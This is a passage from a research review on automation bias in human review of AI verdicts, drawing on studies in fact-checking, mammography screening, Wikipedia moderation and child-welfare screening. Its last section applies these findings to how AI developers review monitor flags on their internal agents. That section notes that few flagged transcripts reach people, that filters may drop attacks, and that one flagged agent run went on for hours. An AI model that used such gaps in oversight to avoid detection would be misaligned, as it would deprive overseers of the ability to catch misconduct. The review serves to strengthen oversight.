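Explanations may do this partly by making the evidence seem unnecessary. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims each. Everyone saw the verdict and a confidence score, and could click to reveal the two documents the AI had used. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest neither. People used the documents less when they had an explanation, but still consulted them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

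Warren and colleagues found that people in every condition considered the documents the most useful source. Those who trusted the AI more used its explanations more, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. The documents were one click away, which probably encouraged people to read them. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues describe, the evidence was on external websites, and people clicked at least one link only 22–28% of the time.

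The question put to reviewers may also matter. In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and found that they often read the documents and ignored the AI. To get people to engage with the AI's output, the researchers instead asked them whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and added a time limit. In a monitoring pipeline, asking "did the agent leak a password?" would similarly direct reviewers to the log, and asking "is this flag correct?" would direct them to the verdict. The pilot involved only five people, so it is only a reason to test the wording.

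### Attitudes to AI and overcorrection

Some people are more inclined than others to accept what an AI tells them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas figures in tables from company reports. Each table appeared below a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to say whether the statement was correct. Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without an AI, so that they could control which ones were wrong.

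Each person checked ten tables. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. Beck and colleagues measured performance on the other seven, of which four were wrong and three were correct. They also varied whether people who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, and whether the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75.

Three early errors made no meaningful difference to how people judged the later figures. In the Berlin simulator, by contrast, seeing one wrong diagnosis reduced later errors by more than three quarters. People become more careful after an error only if they notice it, and participants who accepted the early figures had little reason to change their approach. The bonus had no clear effect either, perhaps because it was too small or too hard to win, or because people were already doing their best.

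People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation, so their experience of the task cannot explain their answers. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reported a similar result, in which people who accepted more of an AI's biased advice were also more likely to trust AI in healthcare (a correlation of 0.35), but there it is harder to rule out that the task affected their answers.

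Sceptical participants also rejected correct figures more often, a mistake Beck and colleagues call overcorrection. Scepticism helped in this experiment partly because more than half of the figures that counted were wrong. Suppose sceptics catch 10 percentage points more of the wrong verdicts but also reject 5 points more of the correct ones. They would be about 3.6 points more accurate overall if four in seven verdicts were wrong, but 3.5 points less accurate if one in ten were wrong.

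Selecting sceptical people for every review team would therefore be a mistake. Where most flags are correct, a sceptical reviewer could dismiss flags that correctly identify abuse or a misbehaving agent.

Requiring people to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one made them reject fewer. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Average accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% compared with 66%), but Beck and colleagues found no difference in their statistical model. They nevertheless emphasise the harm, including in the journal version of *Bias in the Loop* (2026). In a moderation tool, requiring a written reason to dismiss a flag but not to confirm one could similarly lead to more confirmations. Whether this helped would depend on how many of the flags were false.

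How often people noticed an error depended on what they had to understand. They caught 82% of misread numbers, such as those with two digits swapped, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke the task's definitions, for example because a value did not cover the whole company. The definitions were at the bottom of every screen, so people did not have to remember them.

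Content reviewers can probably check whether a monitor quoted a post accurately more easily than they can judge whether the post meets a platform's definition of harassment. If so, highlighting the relevant words might help them check the quote but do little to help them judge harassment. People spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds on average), so no one could have told from review times that they were struggling.

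The 31% does not necessarily reflect automation bias, because everyone in the experiment saw the supposed AI answer. Without it, some people might still have chosen the same wrong figure from the table because they misunderstood the definitions. A comparison group that had to find the figures unaided would have shown how much the displayed answer contributed.

### Looking beyond the flagged place

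The fact-checkers and the people checking emissions data each had one claim to judge. A reviewer of a program or an advert also has to look for problems the AI has not flagged. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano and colleagues had 29 experts review programs with and without a review written by a language model, and recorded more than 50 hours of their work. When the experts had the AI's review, they tended to concentrate on the parts of the code it covered instead of looking for problems elsewhere.

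The experts agreed with most of the issues the AI had raised. When they started from its review, they reported more minor problems than when they worked alone, but not a larger number of serious ones, and they saved no time. This is good evidence that an AI's comments redirect people's search, but it does not show that the AI made the experts miss a larger number of serious problems overall. The language models of 2024 were also much weaker than current ones. A better AI might flag more of the serious problems, so people who looked only where it pointed would miss fewer of them, though they would still miss any it failed to flag.

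Reviewers may also accept too many of the AI's findings, though the advert study does not clearly show this. Its five reviewers accepted 75% of the AI judge's product findings, while the judge's precision on the separately labelled scenes was 46%. Agarwaal and colleagues attribute the gap to the reviewed adverts probably containing a higher share of defects, and their figures make this plausible. In the labelled set, the judge flagged 26 of 29 defective scenes and 30 of 91 sound ones. In the reviewed adverts, it flagged 70% of scenes. If it performed equally well there, about 65% of those scenes were defective and about 84% of its flags were correct. Reviewers who accepted 75% of findings would then have been slightly too strict, if anything.

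But two people who reviewed half of these adverts without seeing the findings marked an average of only 26% of scenes as defective. If that were the true share, the judge should have flagged about 48% of scenes, but it flagged 70%. Either the unaided reviewers missed most of the defects, or the judge raised many more false flags on these adverts than on the labelled scenes. The labelled set excluded 26 scenes on which people had disagreed. These were probably hard cases, so leaving them out may have made the judge look more accurate than it was.

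The reviewers accepted 90% of findings about garbled text on a product but 61% of those about its shape, colour, logo or markings. They could easily confirm garbled text by looking at the scene, but confirming a small error in shape required a careful comparison with the catalogue photos. The judge may also have been right more often about text, so these figures alone do not show how carefully reviewers checked.

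The gap between aided and unaided reviews remained even when unaided reviewers took as long. When Agarwaal and colleagues considered only unaided reviews that lasted at least 4.1 minutes, the typical length of a review with findings, people marked 35% of scenes. With findings, the majority marked 65% of scenes in the same adverts. Unaided reviewers may have looked at the wrong details, or aided reviewers may have accepted too many findings.

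The page's fixed questions also covered unflagged parts of the advert, which guarded against reviewers looking only at what the judge had flagged. Reviewers reported a problem with the script in 88 reviews, and in 60 of them the judge had not flagged the script. If the page had asked only about flagged parts, reviewers would probably have missed many of these problems. A transcript reviewer could answer a similar list of fixed questions, such as whether the agent disabled a security check or accessed files it did not need. However, the adverts were only 15 seconds long, and such questions are much easier to answer thoroughly for a short video than for a long transcript.

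### Moderating disputes

Content moderators often have to judge which side is more credible when no single document settles the matter. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied this using real disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Fifty participants each said which side they supported in 70 disputes. Half of them also saw a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI.

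The researchers tested whether irrelevant signs of power influenced people's decisions by comparing original disputes with altered versions. In the altered versions, one side cited platform rules, threatened consequences, offered or demanded compensation, used technical language or added irrelevant detail. Without suggestions, people shifted towards the business in all five cases, sometimes even when the customer's statement was the one that had changed. For example, they tended to see a business's offer of compensation as sincere but a customer's request for it as unreasonable.

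With suggestions, most of these biases weakened, and technical language no longer had a reliable effect. However, people became more likely to side with the business when a statement included a link that supposedly led to supporting rules but was empty. Checking the link would have revealed this, so the suggestions evidently did not make participants verify everything.

The explanation given with a suggestion also mattered. Suggestions came with reasons to support one side, reasons to doubt the other, or both. Reasons to doubt the other side could make people more willing to support the customer, who was usually in the weaker position. A moderator could therefore respond differently to two verdicts with the same label if their explanations differed.

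Li and colleagues based every suggestion on the judgments of several real moderators and selected clear, relevant reasons, so the suggestions were better than many monitors' verdicts would be. Their experiment shows that good suggestions can reduce some human biases, but it doesn't show what happens when a suggestion is wrong. They measured participants' decisions, not how thoroughly participants read the disputes. Each group had 25 people, so the changes in individual biases are uncertain.

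### When the label says "AI"

People may follow a wrong verdict because it came from an AI, or because someone had already made a judgment. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated these two causes in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*) by giving people the same verdict with different labels.

In one experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had assigned the grade, and the other half read that an AI had. The exercise had five answers, each marked as right or wrong. In the "harsh" version, four were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the "lenient" version, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2. Teachers then gave the grade they thought the student deserved.

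When the original grade of 5 was too low, teachers' own grades were about 1.4 points from the fair grade if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's, and about 1.6 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.3 points, so the remaining error was 22% larger with the AI label. When the original grade was too high, the label made no reliable difference, and teachers' grades were nearly 2 points from the fair grade with either label.

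The AI label therefore made teachers less ready to correct a mistake that hurt the student, but not one that helped the student. If moderators behave similarly, they might overturn an AI's false accusation against a user less readily than a colleague's. But a large error also remained when the wrong grade came from a colleague, so most of the error in this experiment would have remained if the AI's involvement had been hidden.

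The reason for the difference is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute it mainly to teachers' belief that the AI was competent, but they also report that in both versions teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying that choice.

The teachers could see everything they needed in the marks beside the answers, so they hardly had to search. This makes the result closer to automation bias than to complacency. In a real queue, where the evidence is further away, reviewers might also search less, which could add to the effect. Each teacher also graded only one exercise, whereas a moderator sees hundreds of verdicts and may learn where the AI tends to go wrong.

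*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) describes a field experiment in which people screened creative ideas with an AI's help while researchers tracked their mouse movements. Screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's recommendations to fail an idea on objective grounds overrode them more often, especially when the AI gave a written explanation. So an explanation can sometimes lead people to question a verdict instead of accepting it. However, the researchers did not assign people to look more closely, and some screeners may have spent longer on a recommendation because they already doubted it.

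## Trials and records from systems in everyday use

Many of the experiments used far more wrong verdicts than professionals see at work, and no patient or user suffered when a participant followed one. Records from working systems avoid both problems. But they seldom show how closely anyone examined a case, and researchers often learn the right answer only for cases that someone chose to investigate.

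### The first detection software in clinics

American clinics adopted computer-aided detection before there was good evidence that it helped. The Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998, and public insurers began to pay extra for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with detection software between 2003 and 2009 to 129,807 that they read without it. A cancer counted as missed if the radiologist cleared the mammogram and the woman was diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could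 easily explain. They also cleared almost the same share of healthy women (91.6% with the software and 91.4% without it).

The software looks worse among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it. They caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without. Differences in skill between people can't explain this gap, but differences between workplaces might, since these radiologists had the software at some sites and not at others. They also read only 45,990 mammograms unaided, which would contain about 230 cancers at the average rate for the whole dataset. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup.

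Nearly all of the software's marks were false. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, even on the most optimistic view of its benefits, it produced 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for every extra cancer it helped to find. Radiologists had good reason to dismiss most marks, but they could still have treated an unmarked area as safe. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible lesions if the software had not marked them. Research on alarms describes the same combination, in which people seldom act on a system's warnings but rely heavily on its silence. The clinic records include no reading times or eye movements, so they cannot show whether radiologists searched unmarked areas less.

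### "Normal" tags and late alerts in Germany

Newer AI has done much better in screening programmes. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues report on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the AI. In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for more tests. During the study, radiologists could choose for each case between their usual software and a viewer with AI.

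The viewer combined concurrent and delayed display. It tagged more than half of examinations "normal" in the list of cases, so radiologists saw this verdict before they opened the images. For the 1.5% of examinations that the AI rated highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert, called the safety net, only after the radiologist judged the case normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The remaining cases had neither a tag nor an alert.

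The programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, compared with 5.7 when neither did. Both figures are statistically adjusted for differences between the groups. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

Late alerts probably produced much of the gain. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may overstate the alerts' benefit, because the second radiologist could have caught some of the cancers, and radiologists who expect a late alert may search less carefully beforehand. Radiologists rejected about half of the alerts they saw, so they did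 not simply defer to the AI. Only longer follow-up can show how many of those rejections were mistakes.

The viewer also recorded reading times. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those with no verdict, and 99 seconds on those that triggered the safety net. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, gives 30 to 60 seconds as the usual time for reading a screening examination. The normal tag may well have sped up reading, but the cases that received it were probably also easier. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group, so they could not compare similar cases with and without the tag.

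The rates for examinations that the AI rated normal are a better clue. The published counts give these rates for both groups because the AI also scored the control group's mammograms, although the radiologists reading them used their ordinary software and did not see the results.

| Outcome per 1,000 examinations that the AI rated normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a consensus conference | 51.9 | 50.9 |
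| Recalled for more tests | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsy before any operation | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancer found | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36. The missing 16 could be omission errors caused by the "normal" tag. But with only 45 cancers in total, the difference could also plausibly be due to chance, and the rates are not adjusted for differences between the groups.

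The first row shows no sign that readers passed the tagged cases with too little scrutiny, since they sent just as many to a consensus conference. But for 59% of women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. The other, who had not seen the tag, may have been the one who found many of these cases suspicious. This makes the study a weaker test of complacency, although such an independent check is a benefit of double reading.

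The choice of viewer also distorted the comparison. Some radiologists read the cases tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function. More of the suspicious cases therefore ended up in the control group. The recall rate was higher with AI before adjustment (44.5 per 1,000, compared with 38.4) and slightly lower after adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method in several ways, including an analysis in which the AI should have had no effect and seemed to have almost none, but random assignment would have been more convincing.

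### The Swedish randomised trial

In the Swedish MASAI trial, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard reading by two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up about 7% of the total.

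Radiologists saw the AI's score from the start, both in their list of cases and beside the images. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the software hid these marks until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. The equivalent for an agent transcript would be to show the reviewer a severity score at the start and highlights at the end.

Hernström and colleagues showed readers the score early, hoping to create a "beneficial bias" in which low scores would lead them to raise fewer false alarms and high scores would lead them to miss fewer cancers. Laboratory researchers usually treat this kind of influence as a hazard.

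Radiologists detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). They also made 44% fewer readings in the AI group. They did not accept high scores automatically. They were instructed to recall women whose scores were in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was obviously false, but recalled only 38.9% of these women.

Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer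 interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the trial rules out a large increase but does not establish a reduction. Screening caught 80.5% of all known cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

This is strong evidence that showing professionals an AI's verdict doesn't have to make the whole process worse. If low scores had made radiologists careless enough to miss many cancers they would otherwise have found, more interval cancers should have appeared, unless the AI's help elsewhere made up for the loss.

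The trial cannot separate those two effects because it changed the number of readers and showed them a score and marks at the same time. To isolate the effect of the score, some radiologists would have had to read the same selection of cases without seeing it. Hernström and colleagues also measured workload by the number of readings, not by time or eye movements, so their figures do not show how thoroughly the single reader searched a low-scoring examination.

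Detection seems to have improved as radiologists gained experience. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the system, and perhaps trusted it more as follow-up tests confirmed cancers in women they had recalled. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, growing trust leads to less checking, but if trust did grow here, overall results did not suffer. Feedback was uneven, however, because radiologists soon learned the results for women they recalled, while a cancer that they and the AI had both missed might take two years to appear.

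Invasive lobular cancers were a possible exception to the general gain. Radiologists found 31 with AI and 40 without it. These cancers can look subtle on a mammogram, so radiologists could plausibly miss them. Chance could explain the difference, and Hernström and colleagues cite earlier data that do not support the idea that AI gives lobular cancers lower scores. Still, a loss of this size in one category would not show in the trial's headline result.

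Other programmes have used AI without letting it influence the first reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study hid the AI's results from the radiologists as they read. Examinations that the AI gave a high score then went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had selected them. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hungarian programme in which AI acted as an extra reader after the usual two and flagged cases for further review.

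Hernström and colleagues put the gain in cancer detection from these two approaches at about 4–5%, far below the 29% in their own trial. They suggest that different software, or their decision to show radiologists the AI's information during the reading, might explain the gap. The programmes differed in too many ways to establish the cause, but the comparison does not support the assumption that hiding the AI's verdict is always better.

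### How detection can rise while search falls

A screening programme can find more cancers overall even if its readers examine some mammograms less closely, because cancers are spread unevenly across the AI's scores. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied AI to past Norwegian examinations. The 70% of examinations with the lowest scores contained only 1.8% of the cancers that screening had found.

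Suppose that radiologists working without AI would find 1,000 cancers. With this distribution, 18 would be in the low-scoring group and 982 in the remaining 30% of examinations. If a "normal" tag made radiologists miss half of the 18, they would find nine fewer cancers in that group. If alerts and extra attention helped them find 5% more in the remaining examinations, they would find about 49 more there. The programme would find about 40 more cancers overall, and the nine omission errors would not be visible in that total.

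The real loss could be larger, because the 1.8% covers only cancers that radiologists found. In the same Norwegian data, the top 10% of scores included 93% of those cancers but only 38% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not found. Low-scoring examinations therefore include cancers that the 1.8% leaves out, though many of these cancers may have been impossible to see at screening.

In PRAIM, overall detection appears to have depended little on the examinations that the AI rated normal. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read those examinations in the AI group. The detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% in the actual study.

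The same arithmetic explains why the results of these programmes don't contradict those of the British eye-tracking experiment. The researchers in that experiment deliberately included many cancers that the AI had missed. In routine screening, such cancers would be a small share of the total, so even a large effect on them would barely change the total.

This effect is difficult to find by looking back at missed cancers. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 interval cancers in women who had previously had breast surgery or had markers left in the breast after a biopsy. The AI had given a low score to eight of the examinations, marked the wrong part of the breast in seven, and found the right place in only three. This overlap between human and AI misses does not show that the AI misled anyone, because both are likely to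 miss a cancer that is hard to see.

A content platform would face the same problem if it judged its reviewers by how many violations they removed. That number could rise after the platform introduced the monitor's verdicts, even if reviewers had become worse at catching the monitor's mistakes.

### Wikipedia edits on either side of a threshold

On Wikipedia, volunteers review flagged content in public, and the site keeps a record of every decision. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) studied a tool that highlights suspicious edits in the list of recent changes. A model scores each edit from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be damaging. Above certain thresholds, a coloured flag marks the edit as "maybe", "likely" or "very likely" damaging. Moderators can then undo, or revert, the edit.

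TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared edits with scores within 0.03 of a threshold, a method called a regression discontinuity design. If the threshold is 0.60, an edit scoring 0.601 is hardly more likely to be damaging than one scoring 0.599, but only the first is flagged. A sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is therefore good evidence that the flag caused it. Comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would reveal little about the flag's effect, because flagged edits are worse on average.

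The revert rate also rises gradually with the score, so the researchers had to separate this trend from the jump. In simplified notation, their model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = a(s − c) + τF + b(s − c)F + w

P is the chance that someone reverts the edit, s is its score, and c is the threshold. F is 1 if the edit has the flag and 0 if not. The terms with a and b describe the gradual trend on each side of the threshold, and w allows for differences between language editions. τ is the effect of the flag. For the "maybe damaging" flag, τ was 1.23, so the flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.4.

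The estimates below are for English Wikipedia, but the model drew on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020.

| Threshold | Chance of a revert just below | Chance of a revert just above |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | About 6% | About 17% |
| Likely damaging | About 25% | About 47% |
| Very likely damaging | About 73% | About 80% |

Moderators reverted nearly twice as many edits just above the "likely damaging" threshold as just below it, although the edits were almost equally suspicious. Either they left many damaging edits alone because those weren't flagged (omission errors), or they reverted many good edits because those were flagged (commission errors).

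To check whether flags led moderators to remove good edits (commission errors), TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third person undid a revert. If flags had this effect, a larger share of the moderators' reverts should have been undone. For edits by people without an account, the share fell slightly at both the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.08% to 2.81%, and the "very likely damaging" threshold, from 3.33% to 2.92%. The study detected no change for people who had an account but no profile page.

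This suggests that most of the extra reverts were justified, but the evidence is weak because few people challenge any revert, and the third person may see the same flag as the moderator. If the flag discourages that person from objecting, a fall in objections could be a sign of automation bias.

Flags also made moderators rely less on a cruder shortcut, judging edits by whether the editor had an account. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, they reverted 33.5% of edits by people without an account but only 15.5% of edits by people with one. Just above it, the rates were 50.2% and 44.5%. Without a flag, moderators seem to have given account holders the benefit of the doubt, so reviewers who have no verdict to follow may use another shortcut instead of searching carefully. However, the "maybe damaging" flag increased reliance on a different shortcut, widening the gap in revert rates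 between account holders with and without a profile page.

The main limitation for the study of complacency is that a flag both draws moderators to an edit they might never have opened and influences how they judge it. The jump in reverts combines these effects. It also does not show that flags made moderators search unflagged edits less than they would have without the tool. The researchers tried to compare moderation before and after the tool was introduced, but revert rates varied too much over time. They also had no record of how long moderators examined each edit.

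The "very likely damaging" threshold comes closer to isolating the effect of the verdict, because edits on both sides of it are normally flagged and only the strength of the warning changes. The jump there was much smaller, from about 73% to 80%. Bots revert edits above this threshold on some language editions, so moderators may not have caused all of the increase.

A company with a monitoring pipeline could apply the same method inside its review queue. If reviewers saw only the label, "medium" for scores below 7 and "high" for scores of 7 or more, and opened items with either label, a jump in confirmed violations at 7 would reflect the label and not whether anyone looked. A jump in how much of the transcript they opened would show the label's effect on their search. The method requires that nothing else change at 7, such as the deadline or the reviewer's seniority. The result would apply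 only to cases with scores near 7 and might not hold for a confident verdict that is badly wrong.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault can also provide evidence about how people use verdicts. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied one in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It occurred in Allegheny County in the United States, where hotline workers decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score each case from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

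The county later discovered that some database queries, such as those for events in a family's past, had wrongly returned zeros. The tool had therefore shown some wrong scores, although most were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

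Workers took notice of the tool but did not follow it blindly. Before the tool existed, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for its "mandatory" label, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others.

Comparing cases with the same corrected score is more informative, because the displayed score varies while the model's estimate of the underlying risk stays roughly the same. Among cases that should have had the "mandatory" label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. If a low score had made workers overlook dangerous cases, that share should have fallen.

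Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly labelled an investigation mandatory, they still went ahead in 57% of cases, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. At lower displayed scores, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. So they were better at avoiding omission errors than commission errors. This may reflect sensible caution, since an unnecessary investigation usually does less harm than leaving a child in danger. The need for a supervisor's approval also discouraged them from declining to investigate.

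De-Arteaga and colleagues had no record of which files the workers opened, so they could not show that anyone noticed a wrong score and then looked for the truth. A worker who relied only on the phone call and never checked the score would still appear to have overridden the tool. The corrected score is also still a prediction, though a better one, and may be wrong about a given child. Social workers later opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. That supports the workers' choices, but the families they decided not to investigate have no comparable outcome.

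The fault was probably also easier to overcome than many of an AI monitor's mistakes. It mostly erased facts that workers could still look up in the county's records, and callers often supplied information that the tool never used. If a monitor misunderstands a long transcript, the reviewer may have no comparable information to reveal the mistake. A company that discovers a fault in its own monitor could still learn from it by recalculating the scores and comparing decisions on items that had the same corrected score but were displayed with different scores. The comparison would be most reliable if the fault affected items at random, which it did not in Allegheny County.

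De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers had learned to judge cases before the tool existed and had time to inspect the records. The tool also did not explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the wrong inputs, or persuaded workers that they didn't need to look at the records themselves. It is still unclear whether people who joined the hotline after the tool was introduced would catch its errors equally well.

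## How AI monitoring pipelines differ from the settings studied

The hotline workers in Allegheny County had the caller's account of each case and could look up the records behind a score. A reviewer of AI agents' work at a large developer sees a case only after several layers of software have selected and condensed it. Findings about pilots, radiologists and fact-checkers apply to this reviewer only if similar conditions affect how much the reviewer searches.

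### What AI developers report

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, collects what developers have published about human review of their internal agents. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Software then filters and summarises them, and people read about 50, a figure that Pistillo and colleagues take from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). They estimate the total number of transcripts from the share that monitors flag.

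| Transcripts per week | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts on the platform | 50–100 million | |
| Transcripts that monitors flag | About 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Transcripts that people read | About 50 | 0.05% |

Software therefore sets aside about 1,999 of every 2,000 flagged transcripts before anyone sees them. If one of those shows real misconduct, the reviewers cannot catch it, however careful they are. How well they examine the 50 they do see still matters, because these are presumably the cases that looked most serious. The reviewers are researchers in AI control, a field that studies how to limit the harm from models whose goals may differ from what their developers intended.

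Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's published figures that 0.001–0.01% of its internal coding sessions were escalated for human review. This share is at least ten times Anthropic's, but it doesn't show that OpenAI reviews its agents more thoroughly, because OpenAI's figure counts escalations while Anthropic's counts transcripts that someone read.

Apollo has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures into real agent sessions and counting how many the monitors missed. Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the people who review the flags, and they propose that companies run one. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Either company may have run unpublished tests.

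Little is public about the steps between a monitor's flag and human review, either. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts that staff construct to contain harmful behaviour), but not how many of these get through the later filters to a person. If monitors flagged 95 of 100 synthetic attacks and a filter then dropped 60 of those 95, the published figure would be 95%, but people would see only 35 of the attacks.

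METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

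Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they did not test how well anyone reads a flagged transcript. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions stayed the same.

Review can also come too late, because an agent may keep working in the meantime. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Anthropic says people almost always review a transcript within a week. At 50 a week, reviewing 5,000 flags from a single incident would take nearly two years, though Pistillo and colleagues expect staff could work faster in an emergency.

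### Social media and the law

Social media companies rely on people for far more decisions, but software is taking over the simpler ones. As Meta carries out its 2026 shift to AI, its moderators will see fewer of the easy, correct verdicts that could build their trust in the monitor, and more of the uncertain cases. Jain and colleagues found that people can outperform the AI in such cases, but that its written reasoning misleads them when the AI is wrong.

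European law requires human involvement in some of these decisions but sets few standards for its quality. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform may let software decide to remove a post. If the user complains, all but the smallest platforms must have appropriately qualified staff supervise the decision on the complaint rather than leave it to software alone. Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated systems are and how often complaints led to a reversal. These figures don't show how reviewers handle wrong verdicts that nobody complains about.

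The EU's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of this bias and to disregard or override the output. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation or a developer's monitoring of its own agents. Even where the duty applies, awareness may achieve little. In Kunar and Watson's first experiment, warning people that prompts could make them miss a cancer had no detectable effect.

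### The conditions side by side

Eight conditions could affect how much reviewers search after seeing a verdict. The effects in the table are inferences because none of the studies in the last column took place in a monitoring pipeline.

| Condition | In the studies | In monitoring pipelines | Likely effect on search | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
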